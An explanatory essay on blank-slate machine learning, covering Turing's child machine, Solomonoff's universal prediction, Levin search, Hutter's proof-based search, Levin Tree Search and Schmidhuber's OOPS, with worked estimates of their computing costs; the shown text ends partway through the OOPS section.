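# Learning to learn from nothing: OOPS, Hutter's universal agents and the limits of computing resources

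## What would it mean to learn how to learn from nothing?

A blank-slate learner is a computer program that starts with a general algorithm, a programming language and a way to check success, but no knowledge of the world and no specialised learning method. Its designer gives it tasks and computing time. The program has to find everything else itself, including solutions to the tasks, better ways to search for them, and better ways to organise what it remembers. If this worked, people would only have to write one small piece of software, but running it could take a very large amount of computing time.

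Researchers have worked out a few such proposals in mathematical detail. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability in the 1960s, spent decades on a machine that would learn from problems of increasing difficulty. In the early 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which searches for programs that solve a series of tasks and reuses the programs it has already found. Around the same time Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent that plans by considering every computable environment at once. The hope behind these proposals goes back at least to Alan Turing.

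### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) came to the idea by estimating labour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the imitation game (the "Turing test"), he guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need about fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could write a child's mind and then teach it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program.

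The proposal depends on that supposition, and Turing gave no evidence for it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calls it quite optimistic and thinks the billion digits too low as well, but he accepts that bringing up a child machine would take some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, which is under 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly. Hall also reports that for half a century researchers built learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled at a disappointing level. Many in the field came to call the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall points out that those failures are evidence against the particular machines but not necessarily against every possible machine, though in 2007 he thought that the experiments so far favoured the pessimists.

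Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it. In Turing's scheme a person improves the learning method, whereas Solomonoff and Schmidhuber wanted the machine to improve it.

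Turing had also tried teaching machines. *Intelligent Machinery*, his earlier report for the National Physical Laboratory, introduces "unorganized machines", suggests that the infant human cortex is one, and discusses how to educate simple examples by reward and punishment. He educated one machine until its organisation resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed for the laboratory. By 1950 he had taught a child machine "a few things", but his method was unorthodox and he did not consider it a real success.

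### Blank in what respect?

Learning "from nothing" can mean starting without knowledge, without a method or without memory, and a design may lack one of these but start with a lot of another.

Knowledge of the world is the easiest kind of knowledge to leave out. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world but with a universal "brain" for learning and planning. In a robot's body, it would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch, and without a teacher early on it would run out of battery.

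A learner can lack knowledge of the world and still have a specialised learning method, such as a routine for discovering grammars. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff outlines a "Baby Machine" that starts with little knowledge of particular problems but a very good learning algorithm. He planned to use existing techniques, including grammar discovery, in a central part of the machine that revises its expectations after each solved problem. A learner with no specialised method still needs a general procedure to do anything, usually a search through programs.

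Memory structure deserves more attention than it gets. A designer who gives a learner short-term and long-term stores, or a table of linked facts, has already settled the hard question of how it should organize its memory. AIXI has no such divisions. It keeps its entire history and models the world as short programs, and Hutter concedes that nobody has explored how short-term, long-term, relational or hierarchical memory would emerge from that. OOPS has at least one decision about memory built in, since it stores successful programs where later programs cannot alter them. "From nothing" therefore fairly describes the knowledge these designs start with, but it needs qualifying for their methods and memory.

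### What the designer still supplies

Even the most minimal proposal comes with a programming language, a test of success, a sequence of tasks and a time budget. People can build a lot of help into each of these.

The language matters because it determines which programs are short and therefore easy to find. *Gigamachine* (2017), which describes an incremental learning system for desktop computers, recommends a language with as many ready-made operations suited to the application as possible. If multiplication or the sine function is missing, the system needs a long time to discover it, and the designer needs a longer series of training problems.

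A success test can take very little computation. Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can check each candidate quickly, and if it starts at 51 and counts upwards, it reaches the answer, 81, on its thirty-first attempt. Turing thought of learning as a search of this kind, for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher. OOPS likewise requires tasks whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Many things people would like a machine to learn have no such test. For example, it is not obvious what program would check that a translation reads well.

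The test also gives the learner little information. Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language as well. For a blank-slate learner, the statement of each task has to supply some of the information that rewards and punishments don't.

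A well-made sequence of training tasks gives the learner a lot of information about which ideas are worth having, and anyone who claims that a system learned from nothing ought to count it. Solomonoff called the training sequence perhaps the most critical component of his system. Each problem should force the machine to devise a new concept while staying within its capacity. The simplest form of Levin search tests all programs in parallel and gives each a share of time equal to its probability. With this method, a designer can estimate in advance how long the machine will take to find a known solution, and space the problems accordingly. Solomonoff warned that with some modified searches, designing the sequence can become as difficult as teaching people.

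Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, asks how best to allocate limited computing time among candidate solutions. His rule for OOPS gives each program at most its probability times the total search time. In a one-hour search, a program with probability 1/1024 may run for about three and a half seconds. The rule requires every program to have a probability before it is tried.

### Programs, lengths and probabilities

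In 1936 Turing described a simple imaginary machine with a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a set of rules for what the head does next. As far as anyone knows, some machine of this type can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could follow. Some of these machines, called universal computers, can imitate all the others if the tape holds a description of the machine to imitate. An ordinary laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, and the same hardware can play chess or run a spreadsheet depending on the program. If a computable method of learning exists, a blank-slate learner's language therefore contains a program for it, though that program may be long and very hard to find.

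Length gives a measure of simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a random number of a thousand digits with a row of one thousand 9s. Both take a thousand digits to write out, but a single line of code, a loop that prints "9" a thousand times, produces the row of 9s. In the language C this line has about thirty characters, or roughly 250 bits at eight bits a character. The random number has no pattern for a program to exploit, so the program must contain the number itself, at a cost of some 3,300 bits. (The exact figures depend on the language. The gap between them is too large for any ordinary choice of language to close.)

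A bias, or prior, is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to candidate programs before it sees the task. The standard choice gives a program of *l* bits the probability 2^-l, so each additional bit halves it. This favours short programs, and Rathmanner and Hutter derive it from treating all bit strings alike. Suppose every ten-bit string has the same probability, 1/1024. If a program is three bits long, the remaining seven bits can take any values, so 128 of the 1,024 strings begin with that program. Its probability is therefore 128/1024, or 2^-3. The same calculation works for programs of other lengths. No complete program may form the beginning of another, since otherwise the probabilities could add up to more than 1.

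Solomonoff turned this prior into a method of prediction. Write *x* for the data so far and *U* for a universal computer. The probability of *x* is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, leaving out copies of a program that differ only in useless extra bits at the end. To predict the next bit, one compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 and the total weight of those that continue with 1.

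Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit them: an 8-bit program that prints "01" forever, and a 12-bit program that prints "01" five times and then only 1s. Their weights are 2^-8 and 2^-12, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If it is 0, the 12-bit program no longer fits. The real sum includes infinitely many programs, but it works the same way, keeping every program that fits the data and giving shorter ones more weight.

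If some computable probability distribution generates the data, Solomonoff's predictions converge on the true probabilities, and the total expected error over an endless sequence stays below a finite bound. The bound is proportional to the length of the shortest description of the true process, so simple processes are quicker to learn than complicated ones. Nobody can compute *M* exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general test can identify the programs that will run forever without printing anything more. A computer can only approach the value from below, with no way to tell how close it is.

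### Learning to learn

Metalearning means improving how one learns, as well as the solutions one finds. For example, a learner might have to add up the numbers from 1 to *n* and later multiply them. Ordinary learning gives it two programs. If it also detects that both contain a loop, and raises the probability of programs with loops, it changes its own bias and will find the next program of that kind sooner.

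Solomonoff planned to take this further. His system would hold a small set of problem-solving techniques and an estimate of which technique suits which problem. After each success it would revise the estimate, alter some techniques, and add or delete others. He expressed this updating as a problem of the type the system normally solves, so the system could update itself as one of its regular tasks. In his 2003 outline, the machine relies at first on techniques that people devised, and takes over the updating only later, after suitable training.

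Turing noticed an apparent paradox in the idea of a machine that learns. Its rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so how can learning change them? He answered that the rules that change are less ambitious ones with only temporary validity, and he drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. A fixed core stays in force while the rules beneath it change. One of his examples of a changeable rule was to stop using a method once another had proved quicker. He thought the machine might arrive at some rules of this sort by its own induction, which amounts to metalearning, though he didn't use the term.

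### Three senses of "feasible"

A task is possible in principle if some program would finish it in a finite time, however long that takes and however much memory it needs. Perfect chess is possible in this sense, because a program could follow every line of play to the end of the game. Solomonoff's exact prediction is not possible even in this sense, and neither is AIXI, which depends on it.

A stricter standard is that a task be possible within physical limits, which means the universe must contain enough matter, energy and time for the computation. Perfect chess by exhaustive search does not meet this standard. Rathmanner and Hutter note that there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, and they foresee no growth in computing power that would help. They argue that incomputable tasks and hopelessly large ones are much alike in practice, since both call for approximation, and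 that approximations can be excellent. Deep Blue searched a small part of the tree of possible games, judged positions by rules of thumb, and beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But people who knew chess supplied those rules, so the example is less encouraging than it seems for a learner that has to start from nothing and find its own.

In the strictest sense, something is possible only if someone could afford to do it. Turing made this kind of estimate when he calculated that the work would take sixty programmers fifty years, and he turned to the child machine because he disliked the result. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, was also slow and expensive, but someone did pay for it. Solomonoff reports that by the time of his own later work, some of its harder problems had kept a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors busy for about a month.

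Proofs about universal learners mostly concern the first of these standards, or an ideal beyond it. Schmidhuber thinks AI researchers neglected the theory for decades partly because it was reputed to need too much computation. Solomonoff replied that incomputability doesn't limit practical prediction at all, since one can always use the best approximation that the available time allows. That is true, but it leaves open how good that approximation would be. He considered plain Levin search practical only for very small problems, because the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Harder problems would come within reach only if the learner improved its bias between problems.

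## How can a machine search all programs, and what does that cost?

Levin search tries all programs against a quick test of success and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability, 2^-l for a program of *l* bits. The computer sets a time limit *T* of one step and then does the following:

1. Run each program *q* for at most P(q) × *T* steps, counting the time it takes to check the program's output.
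2. Stop if an output passes the test.
3. Otherwise double *T* and go back to the first instruction.

There are infinitely many programs, but each round runs only those whose share is at least one step, which are the programs of up to log₂ *T* bits. A program that would run forever uses only its share of the steps, because the computer then stops it. Suppose the language had just three programs, of one, two and three bits, and only the three-bit program solved the problem, in three steps including the check. That program gets only two steps when *T* is 16 but four when *T* is 32, so the search ends in that round, after at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 steps in total.

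The mathematician Leonid Levin announced the result behind this method in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, a two-page Russian paper of 1973 that is mostly about another discovery. Levin defines a search problem as one where a fast procedure can check any proposed answer. He lists six such problems and claims that each is as hard as any other search problem, a property now called NP-completeness. The optimal search appears only in a one-sentence theorem near the end, without an algorithm or a proof. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who used an AI model to translate the paper for *The Levin Translation* (2024), remarks that Russian papers of the period were famous for leaving out proofs. Schmidhuber writes only that the procedure above "may be" the one Levin had in mind.

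The theorem was almost left out of the paper. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose work had inspired it, found the idea of optimality too abstract and wanted Levin to publish the other result. Levin got into trouble with the Communist authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything quickly while he still could. Kolmogorov then agreed to let him include the search, as Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem*, an article based on a talk from 2021.

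### The price of not knowing the program

Let *p* be a program of *l* bits that solves the problem, and let *t* be its running time plus the time to check its answer. The search succeeds, at the latest, in the first round where *p*'s share, 2^-l × *T*, is at least *t*, which means *T* is at least 2^l × *t*. If a computer could run every program at once, each at its own fraction of full speed, *p* would finish after 2^l × *t* steps in total. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives this bound for Levin search.

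A computer that restarts with doubled limits takes more steps. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so a round takes at most *T* steps, and all the earlier rounds together take less than another *T*. The last *T* can be almost twice 2^l × *t*, so the total stays below 4 × 2^l × *t*. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, derives half that figure, which is right if *p* uses up its share exactly. A factor of 2 or 4 is small compared with 2^l.

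If a program is 40 bits long, the length of five characters of ordinary text, and needs a million steps to run, the search takes about 10^18 steps, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. At a billion steps a second, that is 35 years, or up to 73 with the restarts. Running the program once it is known would take a thousandth of a second. If the shortest solution is ten bits longer, the search takes 1,024 times as long, or about 36,000 years without the restarts.

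Adding one bit to a program's length increases the search time as much as doubling the program's running time. A 40-bit program that needs a million steps, a 50-bit program that needs a thousand and a 20-bit program that needs a trillion are therefore about equally hard to find. Levin used this equivalence to define a measure of complexity, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. His search tries solutions in increasing order of this sum and covers everything up to complexity *k* in about 2^k steps. The measure applies to single problems as well as families of them, so one can ask how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's theorem.

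### Why anyone would call this optimal

Suppose some unknown program of length *l* solves a problem in *n*² steps at every size *n*. Levin search then needs at most 4 × 2^l × *n*² steps. Because *l* doesn't grow with *n*, the search time also grows as *n*². No other method can improve on Levin search by more than a constant factor as *n* increases. Computer scientists call this asymptotic optimality, and their O() notation leaves out constant factors. Chedid mentions the well-known consequence that if someone proved that polynomial-time programs exist for the NP-complete problems (that P = NP), Levin search would provide a polynomial-time method for finding solutions, even if the proof didn't show how to construct one.

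The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an even cruder search also meets it. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi described a method called SIMPLE, which runs the first program on a list at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on. The program at position *k* gets a fraction 2^-k of the time. On a list in order of length, a 40-bit program is at around position one trillion, so SIMPLE slows it down by a factor with about 330 billion digits. Hutter nevertheless shows that SIMPLE is asymptotically as good as Levin search. Levin search is itself a program on the list, and SIMPLE spends a fixed fraction of its steps running it. A definition of "optimal" that covers both methods is not much help in choosing between them.

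Schmidhuber makes the same complaint in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, using the example of an Olympic 100-metre final. The last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, but that factor still matters.

With few candidates, though, it is sensible to split the time among them. Schmidhuber's example is a programmer who can't decide between depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which explores all paths together. Breadth-first search is often better, but it may fill the fast memory and have to use the disk, which can make it 10,000 or more times slower. Running both at half speed takes at most about twice as long as running the better one alone.

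Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous, and suggests that people are tempted to assume so because the theory ignores them. Human brains evolved for life in trees but still managed to prove Fermat's theorem, so he suspects that they contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. For a search to work that well, its language would have to encode solutions with almost no wasted bits, since each extra bit doubles the search time. Levin asks whether a complete search problem (one to which all the others reduce) has an algorithm that nobody could speed up tenfold, even on an infinite subset of cases. The question is open, and he calls his own view "just a feeling". If he is right, a good language exists, but a designer would still have to find it.

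### Hutter search: proofs in place of tests

Levin search multiplies the running time of the winning program by a factor of 2^l. Hutter's 2002 algorithm avoids this by proving programs correct before it runs them to compute the answer. It starts with a program *p*\* that gives the right answers but may be slow, or with a formal specification of those answers. The algorithm divides the computer's time among three processes.

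Process A gets 10% of the time and generates all the proofs in a formal system of logic. It looks for proofs that some program *p* gives the same output as *p*\* on every input and never takes longer than a time bound *t_p*. Whenever it finds one, it adds *p* and *t_p* to a list.

Process B, which also gets 10% of the computing time, calculates each listed bound for the current input. One program may have a bound of 2*n*³ steps and another a bound of 50*n*², and which is lower depends on *n*. B divides its time as Levin search does, giving each pair (p, t_p) a fraction 2^-(l(p)+l(t_p)), and records the program with the lowest bound so far.

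Process C gets the remaining 80% of the time. It runs the best program on record for one step, then restarts with whichever program is best by then, doubling the number of steps each time. At the beginning, before A has proved anything, the best program is *p*\* itself. When a program halts, C prints its output and all three processes stop. The restarts keep C from getting stuck in a slow program while A and B find a better one.

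Hutter proves that for any program *p* with such a proof, the total time on input *x* is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to calculate the bound. The two constants are

$$d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,l(\mathrm{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(l(\mathrm{proof})^2\big)$$

The factor of 5 comes from process C, whose doubling runs take up to four times as many steps as the bound allows. C has only 80% of the machine, so the factor becomes 4/0.8 = 5. The constant *c_p* covers the time needed to find the proof. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of up to *l* bits, and checking each takes time at most proportional to *l*². Process A has a tenth of the machine, which adds a factor of 10, and another factor of 4 covers the time C may lose before it switches to the new program. If C gets more of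 the machine, the 5 falls towards 4 while the other constants rise. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later told him the factor could be made arbitrarily close to 1.

The factor 2^l remains in *d_p*, where it multiplies the time needed to calculate the bound, which is usually far shorter than the time needed to run the program. If no quick bound is available, one can use the program's actual running time as its bound, but this multiplies the whole running time by 5 + *d_p*. Hutter gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

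### Multiplying matrices

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two *n* × *n* matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2*n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes *c* × *n*^2.81 steps for some constant *c*. Given only the schoolbook method, Hutter search takes at most 5*c* × *n*^2.81 steps plus smaller terms, because process A eventually reaches a proof about Strassen's method. Calculating the bound *c* × *n*^2.81 takes only about (log *n*)² steps. If some method provably takes *d* × *n*² log *n* steps, Hutter search achieves 5*d* × *n*² log *n* plus a constant, even if no mathematician ever discovers the method.

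Levin search does not help with matrix multiplication, because it has to check every candidate answer, and Hutter knew of no way to check a product that was faster than computing it.

Hutter also chose this example because it shows how a large constant can make an algorithm impractical. Strassen's method has a better exponent than the schoolbook method, but he wrote in 2002 that nobody used it, because *c* is so large that the schoolbook method is faster at every practical size. He admits that his own constants cause the same problem, and that although *c* is large, his bounds for *c_p* and *d_p* are "tremendous".

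A proof of 1,000 bits shows what he means. That is only 125 characters of text, and a complete formal proof that two programs always agree would normally be much longer. With the unknown constant inside the O() set to 1, *c_p* is 40 × 2^1001 × 1,000², or about 10^309 steps, which would take roughly 10^292 years at a billion steps a second. The other constant, *d_p*, is smaller, at about 5 × 10^19 for a 40-bit program with a 20-bit time bound. But if the bound takes 100 steps to calculate, the second term alone could take almost 150,000 years at the same speed.

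Hutter suggests some remedies. Process A doesn't depend on the input, so it can resume where it stopped when the next input arrives, and the learner spends the *c_p* steps only once. This helps when the constant is moderate, but 10^309 steps are too many to run even once. A good theorem prover would also find many proofs faster than blind enumeration does. More speculatively, he mentions "holographic" proofs, a format that allows very fast checking, and says that they would reduce both constants to their logarithms. His own formula gives some reason to doubt this, because the exponential part of *c_p* counts the proofs that A has to go through, and faster checking would shrink only the *l*² term.

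Chedid claims to have removed the huge additive constant, but it is still there. His variant applies Levin search to proofs, writing out more of each proof as the time limit grows. He bounds its running time by *t_p*(x) times the square of the proof length, but he assumes that the search stops at a time limit no greater than *t_p*(x). His algorithm can't write out a proof of *l* bits until the time limit reaches at least *l* × 2^l, which is about 10^304 for 1,000 bits. The claimed bound therefore holds only for inputs so large that the program itself would need that long.

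### Why the proofs are necessary

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For each program that solves such a problem, there is another, typically longer, that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, and no computer can generate the whole sequence of ever faster programs. This speed-up theorem seems to rule out what Hutter claims to have built.

Hutter search doesn't contradict Blum's speed-up theorem, because it considers only programs that have both a proof of correctness and a provable, quickly computable time bound. If infinitely many programs in one of Blum's sequences of ever faster programs had both, Hutter search would come within a factor of five of every one of them on large inputs. It would then be a fastest program, up to that factor, and Blum showed that none exists for these problems. So only finitely many programs in the sequence can have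 both, and Hutter search excludes the rest.

The theorem also implies, surprisingly, that a fast program need not be long or full of special tricks. Hutter takes the shortest program that provably does the job, however slow it is, and gives it to his search as *p*\*. The combination is only a fixed number of instructions longer than the shortest program, and it is as fast as any provable program up to the usual constants. A longer program can save only a finite number of steps, though with constants like *c_p* that number can be very large.

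Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the search is not itself among the provable programs. A formal proof of its correctness would also prove the logical system consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove its own consistency. Hutter's argument that the search works is sound, but it has to be made outside the system that process A searches.

### Problems that neither search can take on

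Levin search needs a quick way to test candidate solutions, and it halts only if it finds one that passes. It can find an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, but it can never show that none exists. Hutter therefore lists the yes-or-no version of this problem among those Levin search cannot handle, along with matrix multiplication and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards over time. A modified Levin search can handle optimisation under a time limit.

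Hutter search can handle the yes-or-no question, because a slow program that tries every assignment can serve as *p*\*, but it requires a formal specification instead. Hutter argues that this is often a mild requirement, since people who design algorithms for well-specified problems usually prove them correct anyway. For poorly specified problems, he writes, the theorem "does not help at all", which rules out much of what one would want from a blank-slate learner, such as good translation.

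Schmidhuber notes that constants above 2^500 make no sense in this universe, and that one may regard both methods as "academic exercises" that show how irrelevant O() notation can be in practice. He also quotes Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Hutter is more hopeful. He argues that Levin search has solved "rather difficult machine learning problems" despite a tremendous factor, and that with similar care his own method should become useful. Most of the work he cites is Schmidhuber's, but Schmidhuber calls the same problems "toy problems" and adds that the programs that solved them searched restricted languages. Traditional methods had failed on some of these problems, so the results are some evidence for dividing time among a well-chosen set of candidates, but they don't show that searching all programs is practical.

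### Descendants of Levin search

Some later papers use Levin search for measurement. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts it to define the difficulty of tasks that involve chance, where one successful trial doesn't show that a policy is good. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) uses it to define a notion of time for general problem solvers.

The line of work that runs on practical problems began in 2018 with Levin Tree Search, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It searches sequences of actions, such as moves in a puzzle, and a learned policy gives each action a probability. The probability of a sequence, π, is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The search always extends the sequence with the lowest value of (*d* + 1)/π, where *d* is the number of actions in the sequence. It reaches a solution after examining at most (*d* + 1)/π positions, where *d* and π are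 the solution's. This is Levin's bound with 1/π in place of 2^l and the number of moves in place of running time.

The bound shows how much a good bias can shorten the search. Consider a puzzle that takes 20 moves to solve. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 50%, the search may have to examine 21 × 2^20 positions, or about 22 million. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 90%, the bound falls to about 173 positions.

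*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of Levin tree search that in effect starts a new search from every position it reaches. If the 20-move solution passes through a useful halfway position, the search faces two ten-move problems instead of one long one, and each requires searching about 2,000 positions even with the fifty-fifty policy. That number must be divided by the share of effort that the halfway position receives, so the saving depends on recognising promising positions. The paper's most reliable method gives more weight both to positions in small, newly reached regions of the puzzle and to positions that a neural network estimates to be close to the goal.

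The neural networks started with random settings and learned only from puzzles that the search had solved. When a pass through the training puzzles produced no new solutions, the search got a larger budget. On BoulderDash, a game about collecting diamonds to open an exit, the combined method solved all 100 test puzzles and examined 93 positions on average. Plain Levin Tree Search solved ten. Part of this gap probably comes from training, since methods that did not finish training in the time allowed did much worse. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the two were close, at 1,736 and 1,914 positions, and a conventional search without a policy needed only 1,201.

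How the learner divides up a problem also made a large difference. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) describes an earlier method whose network generates explicit intermediate goals. When Tuero and colleagues filled 30% of the BoulderDash levels with dirt irrelevant to the task, the earlier method solved 11 of 10,000 training puzzles in 278 hours of computing, while the combined method solved all of them in 16.5 hours. These systems learned their bias from very little, but they had the rules of the game, a short list of possible moves and a test for the goal, so they searched a far smaller space than all programs.

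A language model can also supply the probabilities. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, treat each step of a model's written reasoning as a move and use the probability the model assigned to that step. Their version of Levin Tree Search considers at most three continuations at a time. They compare it with a depth-first search that commits to the most promising line and, on most of the tasks, uses additional model queries to judge its own steps. On a set of logic puzzles, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model reached 70.4% accuracy with Levin Tree Search and 49.0% with depth-first search. On sorting short lists, the same model scored 47% with both methods, and the smallest model did equally badly with both at rearranging blocks.

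This search differs from Levin's original in two ways. It stops at the first finished answer without checking it, so the bound limits the time needed to reach an answer but does not guarantee that the answer is right. Its bias also comes from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, which a blank-slate learner does not have.

Schmidhuber and colleagues had already tried in the 1990s to let a search over programs learn its own bias. Their Adaptive Levin search used a fixed learning rate to raise the probability of each successful program and lower those of its rivals for the next search. A restricted version solved some tasks that had defeated traditional reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. But a change that suits the first problem can slow the search on the second, and the method doesn't limit that slowdown. The rule for changing the probabilities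 was also fixed in advance, so the learner could not improve it from experience.

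## How does OOPS use earlier solutions to speed up the next search?

Levin search and Hutter search start every task afresh. A learner that has spent a week finding a program to sort a list gets no help from that program when the next task is to sort a list in reverse. This doesn't affect the searches' time bounds in O() notation, because experience could only reduce the constant factors, which the notation leaves out. Schmidhuber designed OOPS to reduce these factors by keeping each successful program and spending part of the next search on programs that use it.

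### Adaptive Levin search and its side effects

Adaptive Levin search, the earlier remedy, carries experience forward as probabilities. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a version in which the learner has a table with a probability for each instruction at each position in a program. After a success, the learner updates the positions that the successful program occupied, using a learning rate γ between 0 and 1. At each of these positions, the probability *P* of the instruction that the program used rises to *P* + γ(1 − *P*), and the probability *P* of every other instruction falls to (1 − γ)*P*.

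Suppose there are nine equally likely instructions, γ is 0.32, and the solution is four instructions long. One update raises the probability of each of the four from 11% to about 40%, which makes the whole program about 160 times more probable. A program that differs from it at all four positions becomes 4.7 times less probable and takes 4.7 times as long to find. After ten updates that favor the same four instructions, it takes about five million times as long.

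Schmidhuber and his co-authors tried the method on a maze of 23 by 23 squares. A simulated agent could sense only whether the squares ahead, to the left and to the right were free. It first had to find programs leading to the four easiest goals, ten times over, and then do the same with five, six and seven goals. The table gives the number of steps, in thousands, that each method needed the first time through each set of goals.

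| Method | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | 7 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 9 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, starting again from equal probabilities with each new set | 13 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive, keeping its probabilities | 13 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive, keeping its probabilities but undoing harmful changes | 12 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Experience made the search for seven goals almost a hundred times shorter. The figures leave out the earlier training, but the third method took only 1.8 million steps for the whole simulation of forty rounds. With five goals, however, the learner that kept its probabilities was slower than the one that had discarded them, because practice on the first four goals had biased it against the fifth. These results are also for the best of 95 learning rates tried. At high rates, the learner that kept its probabilities failed to find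 many of the goals.

The method in the last row of the table adds a safeguard, the success-story algorithm. From time to time it compares the reward per step since the latest surviving change with the reward per step since the change before that. If the more recent rate is not higher, it restores the probabilities from before the latest change and repeats the comparison one change further back. Schmidhuber and colleagues describe a case where this helped. After reaching goal 5, the learner was strongly biased towards the simplest program for it, but a slightly more complex program that also reaches goal 5 is closer to the solution for goal 6. When too much time passed without new rewards, the algorithm undid some of the changes, and the learner reached goal 6 sooner.

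The safeguard made the method work at every learning rate tested. But it reacts only after a bad change has wasted time, and it doesn't limit how much time is lost.

### A standard that counts the constants

To limit such slowdowns, Schmidhuber needed a definition of "optimal" that doesn't ignore constant factors. Let P(q | r) be the probability of candidate *q* for problem *r* before the search begins, and let t(q, r) be the time needed to create *q*, run it and test the result. A searcher is *n*-bias-optimal if, for every total search time T_max, it solves every problem *r* that has a solution *p* with

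$$t(p,r) \le \frac{P(p \mid r)\, T_{max}}{n}$$

An *n*-bias-optimal searcher takes at most *n* × t/P to solve a problem, where P is the probability of a program that solves it and t is the time needed to run and test that program. If *n* is 1, the searcher is called bias-optimal. If the program has a probability of one in a thousand and takes a second to run and test, a bias-optimal searcher solves the problem within 1,000 seconds, and an 8-bias-optimal one within 8,000. Solomonoff called the ratio t/P the conceptual jump size of a solution.

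This requirement is much stricter than asymptotic optimality. Under the standard prior, the crude method SIMPLE fails it for any fixed *n*, because the longer a program is, the further its share of time falls below its probability. Levin search meets the requirement with an *n* of at most 4.

### Two searches for every task

OOPS takes its tasks in a fixed order. A teacher who wants a program for factorials might make task *n* "compute the factorials of all the numbers from 1 to *n*". For each new task, OOPS does the following:

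1. Set a time limit *T* of two steps.
2. Spend up to half of *T* on programs that begin with the most recent successful program, including that program unchanged. Test them only on the new task.
3. Spend up to the other half on fresh programs, and test them on all the tasks so far.
4. If neither search has succeeded, double *T* and return to step 2.
5. When a program succeeds, freeze it, which means storing it where no later program can alter it.

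Both halves use a form of Levin search. The first half is useful if the old solution already works or only needs an addition. The second is there in case the old solution is a poor one to build on and a different program would handle all the tasks better.

A fresh program's running time is its total over all tasks, so its disadvantage grows with the number of tasks. If thirty tasks take equally long, a fresh program needs thirty times the running time of an extension that OOPS tests on the newest task alone. When the old tasks no longer matter, for example when each task is to find a shorter path through the same maze, OOPS can test fresh programs on the newest task only. The equal split is also adjustable, and Schmidhuber mentions variants that also reserve time for the second and third most recent programs.

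### Programs that grow while they run

OOPS can safely test extensions on the new task alone because of how it builds programs. It starts with one instruction, executes it immediately, and adds another only when execution reaches the empty address after the last instruction. A program that halts or solves its task before reaching that address is complete for that task. Computer scientists call such programs self-delimiting.

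Suppose a frozen program solves the first nine tasks without needing any instruction beyond its end. If OOPS appends instructions for task 10, they never run on the first nine tasks and so cannot spoil those results. On task 10, the same program may run past its old end and need the new instructions.

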